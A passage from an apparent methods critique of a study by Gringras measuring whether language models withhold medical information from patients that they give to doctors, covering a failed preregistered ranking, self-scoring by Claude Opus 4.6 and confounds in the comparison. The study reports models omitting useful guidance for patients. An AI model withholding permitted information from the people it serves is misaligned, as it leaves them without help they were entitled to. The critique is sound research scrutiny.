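Gringras had also predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps between patients and doctors, and the plan included a ranking of the models. The rank correlation was 0.10 (p = 0.475), and Gringras reports the hypothesis as unsupported. Gringras proposes instead that each model starts to withhold information once a case is sensitive enough, and labels the comparison between the two accounts as post hoc. Without the plan, Gringras could have presented the second account in the introduction as the original prediction.

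Registration kept the failed test on record, but the test is weak evidence against the original idea because it covered only five models. With so few, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. Gringras also tested whether the correlation was close enough to zero to dismiss, and could not establish that it was.

#### Which scorer to believe

The study's largest uncertainty is in how it measures omission. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the main scores, including those for its own answers, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was not among the models tested, produced the second set. Both sets show a gap on average, but its source differs between them.

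| Model under test | Gap as scored by Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap as scored by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.65 | +0.06 |
| Llama 4 | +0.38 | +0.83 |

The paper's most striking claim, that Opus has the information and withholds it from patients, therefore depends mainly on scores that Opus gave itself. Two physicians graded 100 answers using the same instructions as Gemini, and one of them agreed with Gemini about as well as with the other physician. But those instructions cap an answer's score at 1 if it offers the patient any workable next step, so this agreement does not show that Gemini's scores are the right ones. Gemini gave a perfect score to all ten answers about the sedative, including the five that told the patient to find a prescriber and gave no schedule.

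The doctor's version is also an imperfect control for the asker's identity. It differs from the patient's version in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and in 14 of the 22 pairs the scorer compared responses to the two versions with different model answers. The gap was almost the same in those 14 pairs (0.386) as in the other eight (0.365), so the different model answers probably did not cause it. The differences in wording and clinical detail could still have contributed, and Gringras attributes the gap to the whole framing of the question rather than to the asker's profession.

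In an exploratory follow-up, Gringras tried to separate these causes by rewriting five cases as questions from a professional outside medicine and from a layperson who knew some pharmacology. Five of the six models had omission scores near zero with both new versions. But Gemini, the only scorer in this experiment, had also given those five models' answers to the original patients scores between 0.02 and 0.24, so there was almost no omission for the new wording to remove. The results therefore can't show whether a little apparent expertise is enough to get an answer. Scoring the answers to the original patients first, as a positive control, would have revealed this problem.
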